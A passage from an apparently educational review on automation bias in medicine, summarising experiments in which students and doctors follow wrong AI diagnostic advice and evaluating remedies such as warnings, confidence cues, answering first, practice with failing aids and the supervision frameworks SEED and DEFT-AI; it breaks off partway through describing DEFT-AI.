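Help and harm can be compared more fairly when students are often right on their own. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital on questions about which of five medicines to prescribe. Before the main experiment, the students averaged 61.7% on similar questions, about three times what they would have scored by guessing.

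For each of 15 cases, a student first divided 100 points among the five medicines according to how likely each was to be correct. The student then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time, and divided the points again. The wrong advice came from the model's own mistakes, not from errors planted by the researchers. All the students received advice, and a randomly chosen half also received an explanation, so the experiment measures the effect of adding an explanation to the advice.

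Explanations raised students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, they improved accuracy by 3.3 points overall. As in Teng's trial, explanations made students more certain when the AI was wrong, here by 4.6 points. Khanna and colleagues used the revised points to infer how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was. With explanations, students revised their answers as if the AI were right 88% of the time in the cases it got right and 79% of the time in the cases it got wrong. Both figures are too high, but the gap suggests that students had some sense of which advice was weaker.

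Telling students how sure the AI was did not protect them from its wrong advice. Half the students saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw the AI's top two with probabilities, such as 70% for atorvastatin and 30% for fenofibrate. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' scores by 6.6 points if they saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they did not. Khanna and colleagues think the explanation resolved the doubt that the probabilities had raised.

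### Following wrong advice and keeping wrong answers

The Swedish ear study suggests that students who give in to a wrong AI answer may not always accept a right one. Hedman and colleagues tested 78 medical students in the later part of their degree and 181 primary care doctors, most of whom were still training in general practice. Participants judged whether each of 21 photographs showed a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or an acute infection. Every photograph came with the same story of an 18-month-old boy with a cold and three days of earache. Participants then saw the photographs again in a new order, with the invented AI's probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

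Students' overall accuracy rose from 64% to 74%. It rose from 69% to 83% when the AI was right, but fell from 35% to 17% when the AI was wrong.

To describe how people used the advice, the researchers calculated three indices. "Technological impact" compares the odds of an error without and with the AI, and a value above 1 means that the AI helped on balance. It was 1.4 for all participants and 1.2 for students. The other two cover only cases in which the participant's first answer and the AI's differed in correctness:

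- **Automation bias** starts with people who were right when the AI was wrong. It divides the number who went on to answer wrongly by the number who stayed right. Across all participants, 174 changed to a wrong answer and 148 did not, which gives 1.2.
- **Detrimental algorithmic aversion** starts with people who were wrong when the AI was right. It divides the number who stayed wrong by the number who corrected themselves. The counts were 746 and 784, which gives about 0.95.

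The percentages below restate each index as the share of such cases that ended in a wrong answer.

| Clinical experience | Automation bias | Gave up a right answer | Algorithmic aversion | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 1.4 | 58% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Doctors, up to 5 years | 1.2 | 55% | 1.0 | 50% |
| Doctors, 6–10 years | 1.1 | 52% | 0.75 | 43% |
| Doctors, 11 years or more | 0.9 | 47% | 0.68 | 40% |

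Students over-relied and under-relied on AI more than anyone else. This may be because they found it hard to judge which answer was right. Someone who can't tell will switch to the AI's answer about as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Too much or too little trust in AI would not easily explain both errors.

The study's indices are less exact than they look, because the three photographs with wrong AI answers happened to be difficult. Before seeing any advice, students were right on 35% of them, and guessing among three diagnoses would give 33%. A student who guessed correctly and then guessed again would change to a wrong answer two times in three, which would give an automation bias of 2 even if the AI had no influence. The AI clearly did influence students, because accuracy fell to 17%, while repeated guessing would have left it at about 35%. But the study's automation bias of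 1.4 reflects both that influence and the students' uncertainty.

The published figures are also inconsistent. In the accuracy table, participants were right 83% of the time when the AI was right, but the counts used to calculate the indices give 78%. If 83% is correct, participants may have kept wrong answers less often than the aversion index suggests.

### When the errors come from a real AI

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used an AI's real errors instead of invented ones. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but poorly on hospital X-rays, and it was right on 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. It gave one of its wrong answers with 99.3% confidence. The participants were 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also report on them. The students were therefore not medical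 students, but medical students would also be familiar with the task, which was to decide whether an X-ray of the arm or hand was abnormal.

Each person judged three examinations, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally saw its verdict and percentage confidence.

| | AI right: before and after advice | AI wrong: before and after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Student radiographers | 44.3% → 57.3% | 59.0% → 49.4% |
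| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% → 65.2% | 68.6% → 64.3% |

Students' accuracy rose 13.0 points when the AI was right and fell 9.6 when it was wrong. The qualified radiographers gained slightly more and lost less than half as much. This comparison is rough, because the difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant and the students' final figure with a wrong AI rests on only 53 decisions. The students also started at 49.9% overall on a yes-or-no question, which is about what guessing would produce.

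The heatmaps, which researchers often propose as a way for users to check an AI's reasoning, seem to have confused the students. On examinations that contained an abnormality, students' accuracy fell from 63.3% to 50.7% after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 59.9% after they read the AI's verdict.

### Whether wrong advice does more harm than right advice does good

In an experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 photographs. LLM explanations produced the largest gains of any format when the AI was right and the largest losses when it was wrong.

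If an AI's correct advice raises accuracy by G points, its wrong advice lowers accuracy by L points, and it is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, then the average change in accuracy is (1 − *e*)G − *e*L. This change is zero when *e* equals G ÷ (G + L). The last column applies this formula to each experiment.

| Experiment and participants | AI right | AI wrong | Error rate at which help and harm cancel |
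|---|---|---|---|
| Teng: preclinical medical students | +2 | −12 | 14% |
| Khanna: medical students (effect of the explanation only) | +6.3 | −4.9 | 56% |
| Hedman: medical students | +14 | −18 | 44% |
| Rainey: student radiographers | +13.0 | −9.6 | 58% |
| Xu: lay people with LLM explanations | +13.4 | −21.1 | 39% |

Wrong advice did more harm per case than correct advice did good in three of the five experiments and less in two, so Teng's asymmetry is not a general rule. Part of the variation comes from participants' starting accuracy. In the ear study, students already scored 69% on the cases the AI got right, so they could gain at most 31 points there. On the cases it got wrong, they could lose at most 35. They gained 14 and lost 18, about half of what was possible in each direction.

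In four of the experiments, an AI would have to be wrong in well over a third of cases before people were better off without it. Teng's trial is the exception, with a threshold of 14%, but that figure is unreliable because the two-point gain was not statistically significant. The formula also treats G and L as fixed, but people adjust to the AI they have. For example, student radiographers rated their trust at 4.1 out of 5 before the study and 3.4 after only three examinations.

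### What experience protects against

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the usual reference for the effect of experience, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% in both groups to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced ones. Sánchez cautions that evidence of this kind comes from single or limited studies, which do not establish how large or lasting the effect is.

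The results for residents in Dusunceli Atman's study are more hopeful. The residents chose the next step for each patient, such as a biopsy or a routine scan in a year.

| Choosing the right next step | AI estimate sensible | AI estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For cancers, the junior residents fell from 92% to 48% when the AI's estimate was falsely low. The senior residents hardly changed, and they noticed when the estimate was wrong. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 5 out of 5 when it was sensible to 1 when it was wrong, while the juniors' fell only from 4 to 3.

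Residents with four or five years of training resisted errors that misled Dratsch's experts, but the tasks were different. Dratsch's readers had to interpret mammograms, while the residents read written reports that already described the findings. The false estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and a doctor who knows how a suspicious lump is described can see that a low cancer risk doesn't fit. There were only ten residents in each group, and no one worked without an AI estimate, so part of the juniors' fall may be due to losing a correct hint. All the seniors had also completed a placement in breast imaging, so the study can't separate the effect of that placement from that of general seniority, a distinction that would matter a great deal to teachers.

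In the ear study, when the AI was wrong, the accuracy of doctors with at least 11 years' experience fell from 56% to 36%. This 20-point drop was slightly larger than the students' 18-point drop, and the experienced doctors remained more accurate than the students because they had started from a higher baseline. These results contradict Hedman and colleagues' statement that the most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions".

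Wrong advice can seem harmless when doctors' unaided accuracy is already low. In their second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph, and found that wrong advice with an LLM explanation did not reduce their accuracy. But unaided, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few right answers to give up. Better evidence that experience helped comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. They deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the experienced doctors did, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI. The doctors' resistance also weakened when they saw the AI's answer first.

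Doctors who check sources can be misled by what they find. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians an LLM that looked up and cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians answered each question alone, read the AI's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

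When a physician was right and the AI wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians already leaning towards the AI's answer may have judged its sources more favourably. Still, these were specialists who opened and read the references, as a careful student would be told to do. A source can be genuine and relevant without settling which diagnosis the patient has.

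Overall, the physicians in Chanda's study kept a right answer against a wrong AI about 65% of the time. In the ear study, doctors with at least 11 years' experience did so 53% of the time, and medical students 42%. The tasks differ too much to rank the groups strictly, but no group came close to 100%. The Lahore physicians also did worse with planted errors, even though they had taken a course on AI.

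Khanna's results show that knowledge can increase the loss. Explanations of wrong advice most hurt students who were competent but suitably unsure of themselves. These students lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong and gained only 3.6 when it was right. In the Lahore case, a student who doesn't know that ALS spares the eyes has no right answer to give up, while one who suspects myasthenia but feels unsure may be talked out of it by a fluent argument for ALS.

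### From planted errors to patients

A planted-error experiment can show that over half of students give up a right answer when an AI contradicts it. It can't show how often this would happen in a hospital, because the researchers decided how often the AI would be wrong and on which cases. The earlier example of 1,000 patients, with an AI that is right 90% of the time and a student who is right 60% of the time, shows how much this matters. If that student behaved like those in the ear study, the patients about whom only one of the two was right would divide roughly as follows:

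| | Patients | Student ends up right | Student ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student was right at first | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| Only the AI was right | 360 | 171 | 189 |

The AI's advice would lead the student to abandon a right diagnosis for 35 patients and to adopt one for 171. The largest group is the 189 patients whom the student would still misdiagnose despite correct advice. These numbers are only an illustration, because the switching rates come from a study of eardrum photographs. But they show why automation bias may not cause most of the harm even when the automation bias index is high. If the AI is rarely wrong, even a very suggestible student has few chances to be misled.

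Results from less artificial cases fit this pattern. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, first-year residents read X-rays from a real group of children, first alone and then with an AI. Alone, they diagnosed 87.5% of the patients correctly. With the AI, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandoned a right one in 1.5%. This was still a reading exercise, and the pressure of a waiting room or a worried parent could change how carefully a doctor checks.

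The experiments also don't show whether teaching helps. Senior residents resisted wrong estimates better than junior ones, but they had several more years of practice, and a two-hour class may not have the same effect. Testing a single class before and after a lecture wouldn't settle the question either, because students may find more errors simply from knowing that some of the advice is deliberately wrong. To test teaching, researchers need to randomly assign students to receive it or not, then give both groups new cases in which the AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that students who merely distrust the AI more don't appear to have improved.

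## Experiments on what helps people reject wrong AI advice

Most experiments on remedies do not meet that test. Researchers usually change one thing, such as adding a warning, and see whether people follow wrong advice less often. The participants are mainly qualified doctors or students outside medicine, and some results are averaged over both right and wrong advice.

### Courses in AI literacy

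A course might protect doctors by telling them that LLMs make fluent mistakes, or by teaching them how to find those mistakes. The physicians in the Lahore trial had some teaching of each kind. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that their 20 hours of training covered what LLMs can do, how to write requests and how to evaluate the output critically. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group marked the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. Participants averaged 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% when three of the six recommendations contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group whose advice included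 errors.

These averages understate the effect of a planted error because they include three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, and all six cases were about equally hard, the physicians who saw errors would still have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases that contained one, a loss of almost 30 points.

Every participant had taken the course, so neither figure measures its effect. Untrained physicians might also have scored 62%, or only 40%. The comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so part of the gap comes from help that the other physicians did not get. The trial does show that wrong suggestions can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of AI literacy training. To measure the course's benefit, researchers would have to give the same faulty advice to untrained physicians.

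### Warnings and cues

Warnings are easy to give, but Lyell and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of theirs because they gave it to all their students. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) made that comparison possible by warning only some participants. Their 175 university students, whose average age was 18.5, played clinicians looking for an invented disease. They sorted pictures of tissue as positive or negative according to whether most of the cells were dark or light, after first showing in practice that they could do it.

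The students then sorted 60 pictures with an AI's label above each one. The AI mislabeled ten pictures, each with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and labeled the rest correctly. One group had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another had read that 80% were correct, and a third had read nothing about its accuracy. Finally, the students sorted 25 pictures without the AI.

| What students read about the AI | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same kind of picture after the AI had gone | Errors on equally difficult pictures where the AI was right |
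|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 80% correct | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Nothing | 29% | 19% | 5% |

Students who read about the errors followed the wrong labels less than half as often as those who read nothing, and they did about as well when the AI was right, as a good remedy should ensure. But the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference between those two groups was clear only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures, and the "80% correct" group did not differ reliably from either. When Vicente and Matute allowed for the fact that half the students looked for dark cells and half for light ones, the differences between groups in the AI-assisted phase fell just short of statistical significance.

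The warning more likely worked by keeping the students who read it looking at the cells than by teaching them how often the AI failed. Students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates (27% and 35%), but they had still followed its errors.

In two further experiments, Vicente and Matute showed people a general message that AI can make errors and show bias. People who saw it were less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes later, but those who had both the AI and the message still made more errors than people who worked alone. Anyone who looked could see the right answer in this task. A warning may help less in a case like the one from Lahore, where a student also has to know the diseases.

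A more targeted cue marks which answers the doctor should distrust. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 physicians had at least ten hours of training in LLMs, as the trial's registration required. They worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, as well as an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the mean of scores from three LLMs of different families.

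Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This average combines cases with sound and faulty recommendations, so it doesn't show whether physicians also rejected correct advice more often. If they did, the gain on the faulty cases outweighed the loss on the sound ones. The physicians saw the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the effects of the two cues can't be separated.

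The cue may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. Other LLMs have a good chance of detecting a mistake that a researcher has put into a sound answer. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, the other models may make the same one, since different models often gave the same answer in the tests by Bolla and colleagues. The light could then turn green for a wrong diagnosis. The larger problem for teaching is that the light showed the physicians which answers to question, and the trial did not test whether they could identify those answers themselves after the light was removed.

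### Asking people whether the AI is right

A teacher could instead ask students to judge each piece of advice before using it. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians at a Japanese university hospital, in a department for patients whose illnesses are hard to diagnose. Each physician read 20 case histories from real patients, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from AI software that questions patients in the waiting room. The list included the right diagnosis in half the cases. Physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the AI's list.

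The question did not help. Physicians who answered it diagnosed 41.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 46% for those who did not. With so few participants, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from about 13 percentage points worse with the question to 4 points better, so a large benefit for physicians like these is unlikely. Sakamoto and colleagues had planned the study to detect a gain of 15 points.

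The physicians' answers to the question show what went wrong:

| | Right diagnosis on the AI's list | Right diagnosis missing |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought it was there | 87 | 64 |
| Physician thought it was missing | 13 | 36 |

The physicians answered "yes" in 151 of 200 judgements, although "yes" was correct only 100 times. They recognised most of the good lists but also accepted almost two-thirds of the bad ones. They had been told to weigh the AI's reliability but had no information to judge it by. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the physicians needed an objective indicator.

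When physicians judged the list correctly, they also reached the right diagnosis 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Knowing the diagnosis could produce both results, because a physician who already knows that the patient has appendicitis can simply look for it on the list. If that explains the difference, teaching medicine would improve physicians' judgement of AI advice more than teaching about trust would.

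### Explanations and less directive advice

Showing how an AI reached an answer might help readers spot its mistakes. In a randomised experiment with written cases, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. Bokov and colleagues report that the biased advice made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and that adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. In the X-ray study by Rainey and colleagues, heatmaps seemed to confuse student radiographers. A heatmap can reveal that an AI relied on the wrong part of an image. If the AI relied on the right part but misinterpreted it, the reader needs to know what the disease looks like to catch the error.

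Written explanations present a different problem because they give reasons to accept the AI's answer. In Khanna's experiment, they made medical students less accurate when the AI was wrong. Vicente and Matute describe mixed results from research outside medicine. Explanations increased over-reliance in some studies, and a meta-analysis they cite found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

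The AI could also give less advice. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. One system identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots did worse with wrong information from either system than with no system, and they did worst when the system recommended an action. They followed its recommendations even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted them.

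Manzey and colleagues found no such difference in an experiment where engineering students managed faults in a simulated spacecraft. Students followed a false diagnosis about equally often whether the system only named the fault, also listed the repairs, or carried them out as well. But all three versions named the fault, which is the part a student has to resist. Neither experiment tested the medical equivalent of the pilots' less directive system, which would be an AI that set out the findings without naming a disease.

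### Answering before the AI does

Several teaching frameworks use a "commit first" rule, in which students record a diagnosis and their reasons before seeing the AI's. This might work because students who have thought a case through can compare their own answer with the AI's. It might also work because people dislike abandoning what they have written down, which would be less welcome because students would then hold on to wrong answers too.

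The most direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who found that people did better when the AI was wrong if they had answered first. That supports the rule, but the task was to judge a photograph of skin, which takes seconds. A case like the one from Lahore unfolds over a history, an examination and several tests, and a student may have only a vague first impression to commit to.

Everett and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to ordinary diagnosis in a randomised trial where the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. According to Bokov and colleagues, both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, although working with the AI was not clearly better than the AI alone. This is a point in favour of using the AI, but it doesn't show that people should commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. That would require people who answer first to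 do better than people who see the AI first, particularly when the AI is wrong.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not stop the medical students in the ear study or the dermatology physicians in Chanda's study from giving up many of their right answers when the AI disagreed. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's advice first, so the losses might have been greater if participants had not answered first. The ear study may also have used a weak version of the answer-first rule, because participants saw the photographs again in a new order and may not have remembered their first answers.

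Commit first also has students write down their reasons, which could matter more than the diagnosis. A student who has written only "myasthenia" can cross it out when the AI answers ALS. If the student has written "myasthenia, because the lids droop and she is worse by evening," the student can check whether the AI's argument accounts for those two findings. This benefit is plausible but undemonstrated. Testing it would require two groups who both answer first, with only one group writing down reasons.

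### Learning from what happens to patients

Doctors might learn to distrust a faulty AI by seeing whether their patients recover. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

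Patients' labels were unrelated to recovery in both experiments. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated how well the drug worked for each type of patient on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
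| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians kept treating patients according to the labels and ended up believing them. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. Only in the first experiment did the researchers ask physicians about their general attitude to AI and how reliable they thought this AI was, and neither measurably affected how they treated patients.

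Part of the problem was that the physicians' own decisions shaped the evidence. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the recovery rates above, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who compared those totals would conclude that the AI had sorted the patients well, when the difference came entirely from who had received the drug. To discover the error, the physician had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other. In the second experiment, the physician also had to withhold the drug often enough to see that untreated patients did just as well, but on average only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients were left untreated.

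Physicians knew only each patient's label, treatment and outcome, and the researchers did not tell them whether anyone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues suggest that many probably assumed it was a validated system. An earlier version with members of the public produced the same pattern, which suggests that people generally find it hard to learn causes from outcomes. Experience on the wards also seems a poor way to learn them, since outcomes there arrive later and have many more possible causes.

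Nobody ever told the physicians that the AI had been wrong, so the experiment does not test debriefing, in which a teacher can name the error and show which comparison would have exposed it.

### Practice with an aid that fails

The closest test of the simulation idea comes from engineering. Over several years, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology had students supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and gave a diagnosis. The student could accept the diagnosis or check it against tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Checking took effort, as it does for a doctor with other patients waiting, because each reading appeared only after a mouse click and vanished after ten seconds, and the student had two other tasks to do at the same time.

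The Berlin researchers asked whether experiencing a failure has more effect than hearing about one. In an experiment that Manzey, Bahner and Hüper reported in 2006, some trainees encountered false diagnoses during practice, while others only heard that the aid might fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that the trainees who had encountered false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly. But they did not watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent, which is when a missed fault would occur.

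Bahner and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment with 24 students, one of whom they later excluded. They warned everyone to cross-check the aid. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had caught. In the test, the aid missed a fault after nine correct alarms. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed the fault too, compared with 18% of those who had also practised with an aid that missed faults.

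Three faults later, the aid missed another one, and the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18%). The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure during the test what the others had learned in practice. The aid finally gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of all the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had helped students notice them but had not helped them reject a wrong diagnosis.

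The best evidence on wrong diagnoses comes from *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010). The researchers trained 88 engineering students for about four hours to identify faults without help, and admitted only those who passed a test. Half then received a false diagnosis when they started working with the diagnostic aid. The aid was then right either five or 20 times in a row before giving another false diagnosis. The table shows how many students followed that final false diagnosis.

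| Correct diagnoses in between | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single early failure by the aid cut the error rate by about three-quarters. All 88 students had heard that the aid was imperfect and that they should always cross-check it, so the benefit came on top of a warning. The difference comes from only seven people, and the counts are too small to show whether the effect fades after 20 correct answers.

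The students' behaviour in the longer sessions makes the result more convincing. Those who had seen the aid fail opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. The gap lasted through two hours of work, and they took no longer to decide. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly as it kept giving correct advice, but it did not reach the other group's level. Students who simply distrusted the aid would have had little reason to check so carefully before accepting its advice.

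Students who opened the readings did not always reject the false diagnosis. Of the 11 students who followed the last false diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five seem to have been "looking but not seeing", as Lyell and colleagues call it. This problem was more common in the other spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, where 11 of the 18 students who followed a false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it. Students who caught the error in that experiment spent much longer on the readings that didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Similarly, a student could scroll through the whole record in the Lahore case without noticing that it contains no electromyogram.

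The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. In the Berlin results, practice made a difference but did not eliminate the bias, since two students who had already seen the AI fail still followed its next piece of wrong advice. Vicente and Matute cite other experiments in which people who saw an AI fail early followed it less afterwards, but add that a bad first impression can also discourage people from using an AI that is usually right.

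### How far the spacecraft results transfer to medicine

The Berlin experiments resemble a teaching simulation in the most important ways. The researchers randomly chose which students would experience a failure, warned everyone, and then tested the students on a new fault with all the evidence available. None of the medical experiments on warnings, cues and explanations compared doctors or students who were given practice with failures with a group that had none.

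The largest difference is in what the trainees already knew. The engineering students had learned to diagnose seven possible faults by themselves, and two to four readings were enough to identify most of them. They were like a medical student who knows the illness scripts for both myasthenia and ALS and only has to remember to use them. Many medical students don't have that knowledge. Seeing an AI fail may give them a reason to check its advice without helping them do so, which could lead to the general distrust that Vicente and Matute warn about. Practice with failures is therefore probably more useful in cases where students already know the diseases involved.

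The spacecraft also gave better feedback than most patients do. If a student accepted a false diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stayed red, so the mistake was immediately obvious and had only one cause. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw 60 outcomes but learned little from them. A medical simulation can give feedback as good as the spacecraft's, as long as someone tells the student clearly that the AI was wrong.

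The experiments did not test how long the effect lasts. Students saw the AI's early and final failures in the same session, at most a couple of hours apart. A medical school would want students to keep checking an AI's advice months later, when they are using a different AI and being supervised by a consultant.

The benefit is also likely to be narrow. Students who had practised with missed alarms followed false diagnoses as readily as anyone else, and those who had practised with false diagnoses were no more watchful when the aid gave no alarm. If medical students learn in the same way, a session in which the AI names the wrong disease will do little to prevent errors of omission. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include a failure of every function the aid performs.

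## Teaching methods for a disagreement between student and AI

The Berlin students learned from a faulty aid partly because they could see at once from the spacecraft when they had made the wrong repair. In medicine, a teacher usually has to give that feedback in conversation, and in 2025 and 2026 doctors and educators published several procedures for doing so. They wrote mainly for supervisors on hospital wards, but a teacher can ask the same questions in the debriefing after a simulation. All of these procedures are proposals, and none appears to have been tested in a published trial, so the case for each is based on theory and on experiments with other methods.

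### A case in which the student may be wrong

*When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (Heslin, 2026) introduces one procedure through invented cases. In the first, a medical student in an emergency department examines a 52-year-old woman with chest pain. The pain is sharp, changes with her position, and returns when the student presses on her chest. Her heart tracing is normal and she has no worrying risk factors. The student wants to send her home with an outpatient cardiology appointment. A risk tool in the electronic record processes the complaint "chest pain", rates her as intermediate risk, and recommends admission for further tests, including repeated measurements of troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases.

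The student may be wrong in this case, unlike in the Lahore case, where the AI was plainly wrong. Chest pain that returns when the chest is pressed makes a heart attack less likely but doesn't rule it out, and an ECG can look normal early in a heart attack. The case includes no troponin result. Pain that changes with position can also come from pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. Heslin does not reveal the diagnosis, and points out that the student and the tool can disagree without either having made a mistake. The tool may lack information, or its risk threshold may differ from the student's.

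Heslin describes three unhelpful ways for a supervisor to respond. Some supervisors follow the AI without discussion, which discourages students from reasoning for themselves. Others dismiss it outright, so students never learn to use it critically. Still others never mention the conflict, which leaves students unsure who was responsible for the decision. A supervisor who admitted this woman just because the AI recommended it might do the right thing for her but teach the student badly. Heslin recommends discussing the disagreement openly.

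### SEED

Heslin's procedure for that discussion is SEED (surface, explore, evaluate and decide). The table condenses Heslin's questions and adds answers that the student with the chest-pain patient might give.

| Stage | What the teacher asks | What the student might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | What reasoning led to your plan? What does the AI recommend, and where do you differ? | The pain comes from the chest wall, so she can go home. The tool recommends admission. |
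| Explore | Which findings did you weigh most heavily? What information does the tool use, and what might it be missing or assuming? | I relied on the tenderness and the normal tracing. The tool may have had neither. |
| Evaluate | What context does the tool lack? How confident are you, and what would change your mind? What could follow from each plan? | A raised troponin would change my mind. Sending her home could be fatal, while admission might only cost her a night and some tests. |
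| Decide | How would you record and justify your decision, explain it to the patient, and follow her up? | I would write down my findings, the tool's advice and my reasons, and tell her which symptoms should bring her back. |

Heslin bases SEED partly on dual-process theory and on research into how far people should trust automation. SEED also draws on situated cognition, the theory that people learn better in the setting where they will use what they learn. This theory favours bedside teaching over lectures. Heslin also recommends simulations in which students meet a conflicting AI recommendation and get immediate feedback.

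Three of the questions are about what the tool might have missed or assumed, but none is directly about what the student might have missed. A student could show that the tool had no information about the tenderness and still send home a woman whose troponin nobody had measured. A teacher can correct this by also asking what the student did not ask the patient and what the student is assuming.

The final stage has a similar imbalance. Heslin has students justify a decision to override the AI, but not a decision to follow it. If only disagreement requires extra writing, a tired student has a reason to agree. Asking for written reasons for either decision would remove that incentive and let the teacher see whether a student who accepted the advice had thought about it.

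### DEFT-AI

A teacher can use SEED only after noticing a disagreement, and a student who has accepted a wrong AI answer has none to report. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong LLM answers to clinical scenarios. The article proposes DEFT-AI, which adapts an older teaching method and applies whenever a student has used AI, even when the student and the AI agree.

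*Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the journal article, describes the steps:

1. **Diagnosis.** The teacher asks how the student gathered the information and built a differential diagnosis. The teacher then asks which AI tool the student used, what they typed, how they tested the answer with further questions, and whether the AI added to their thinking or replaced it.
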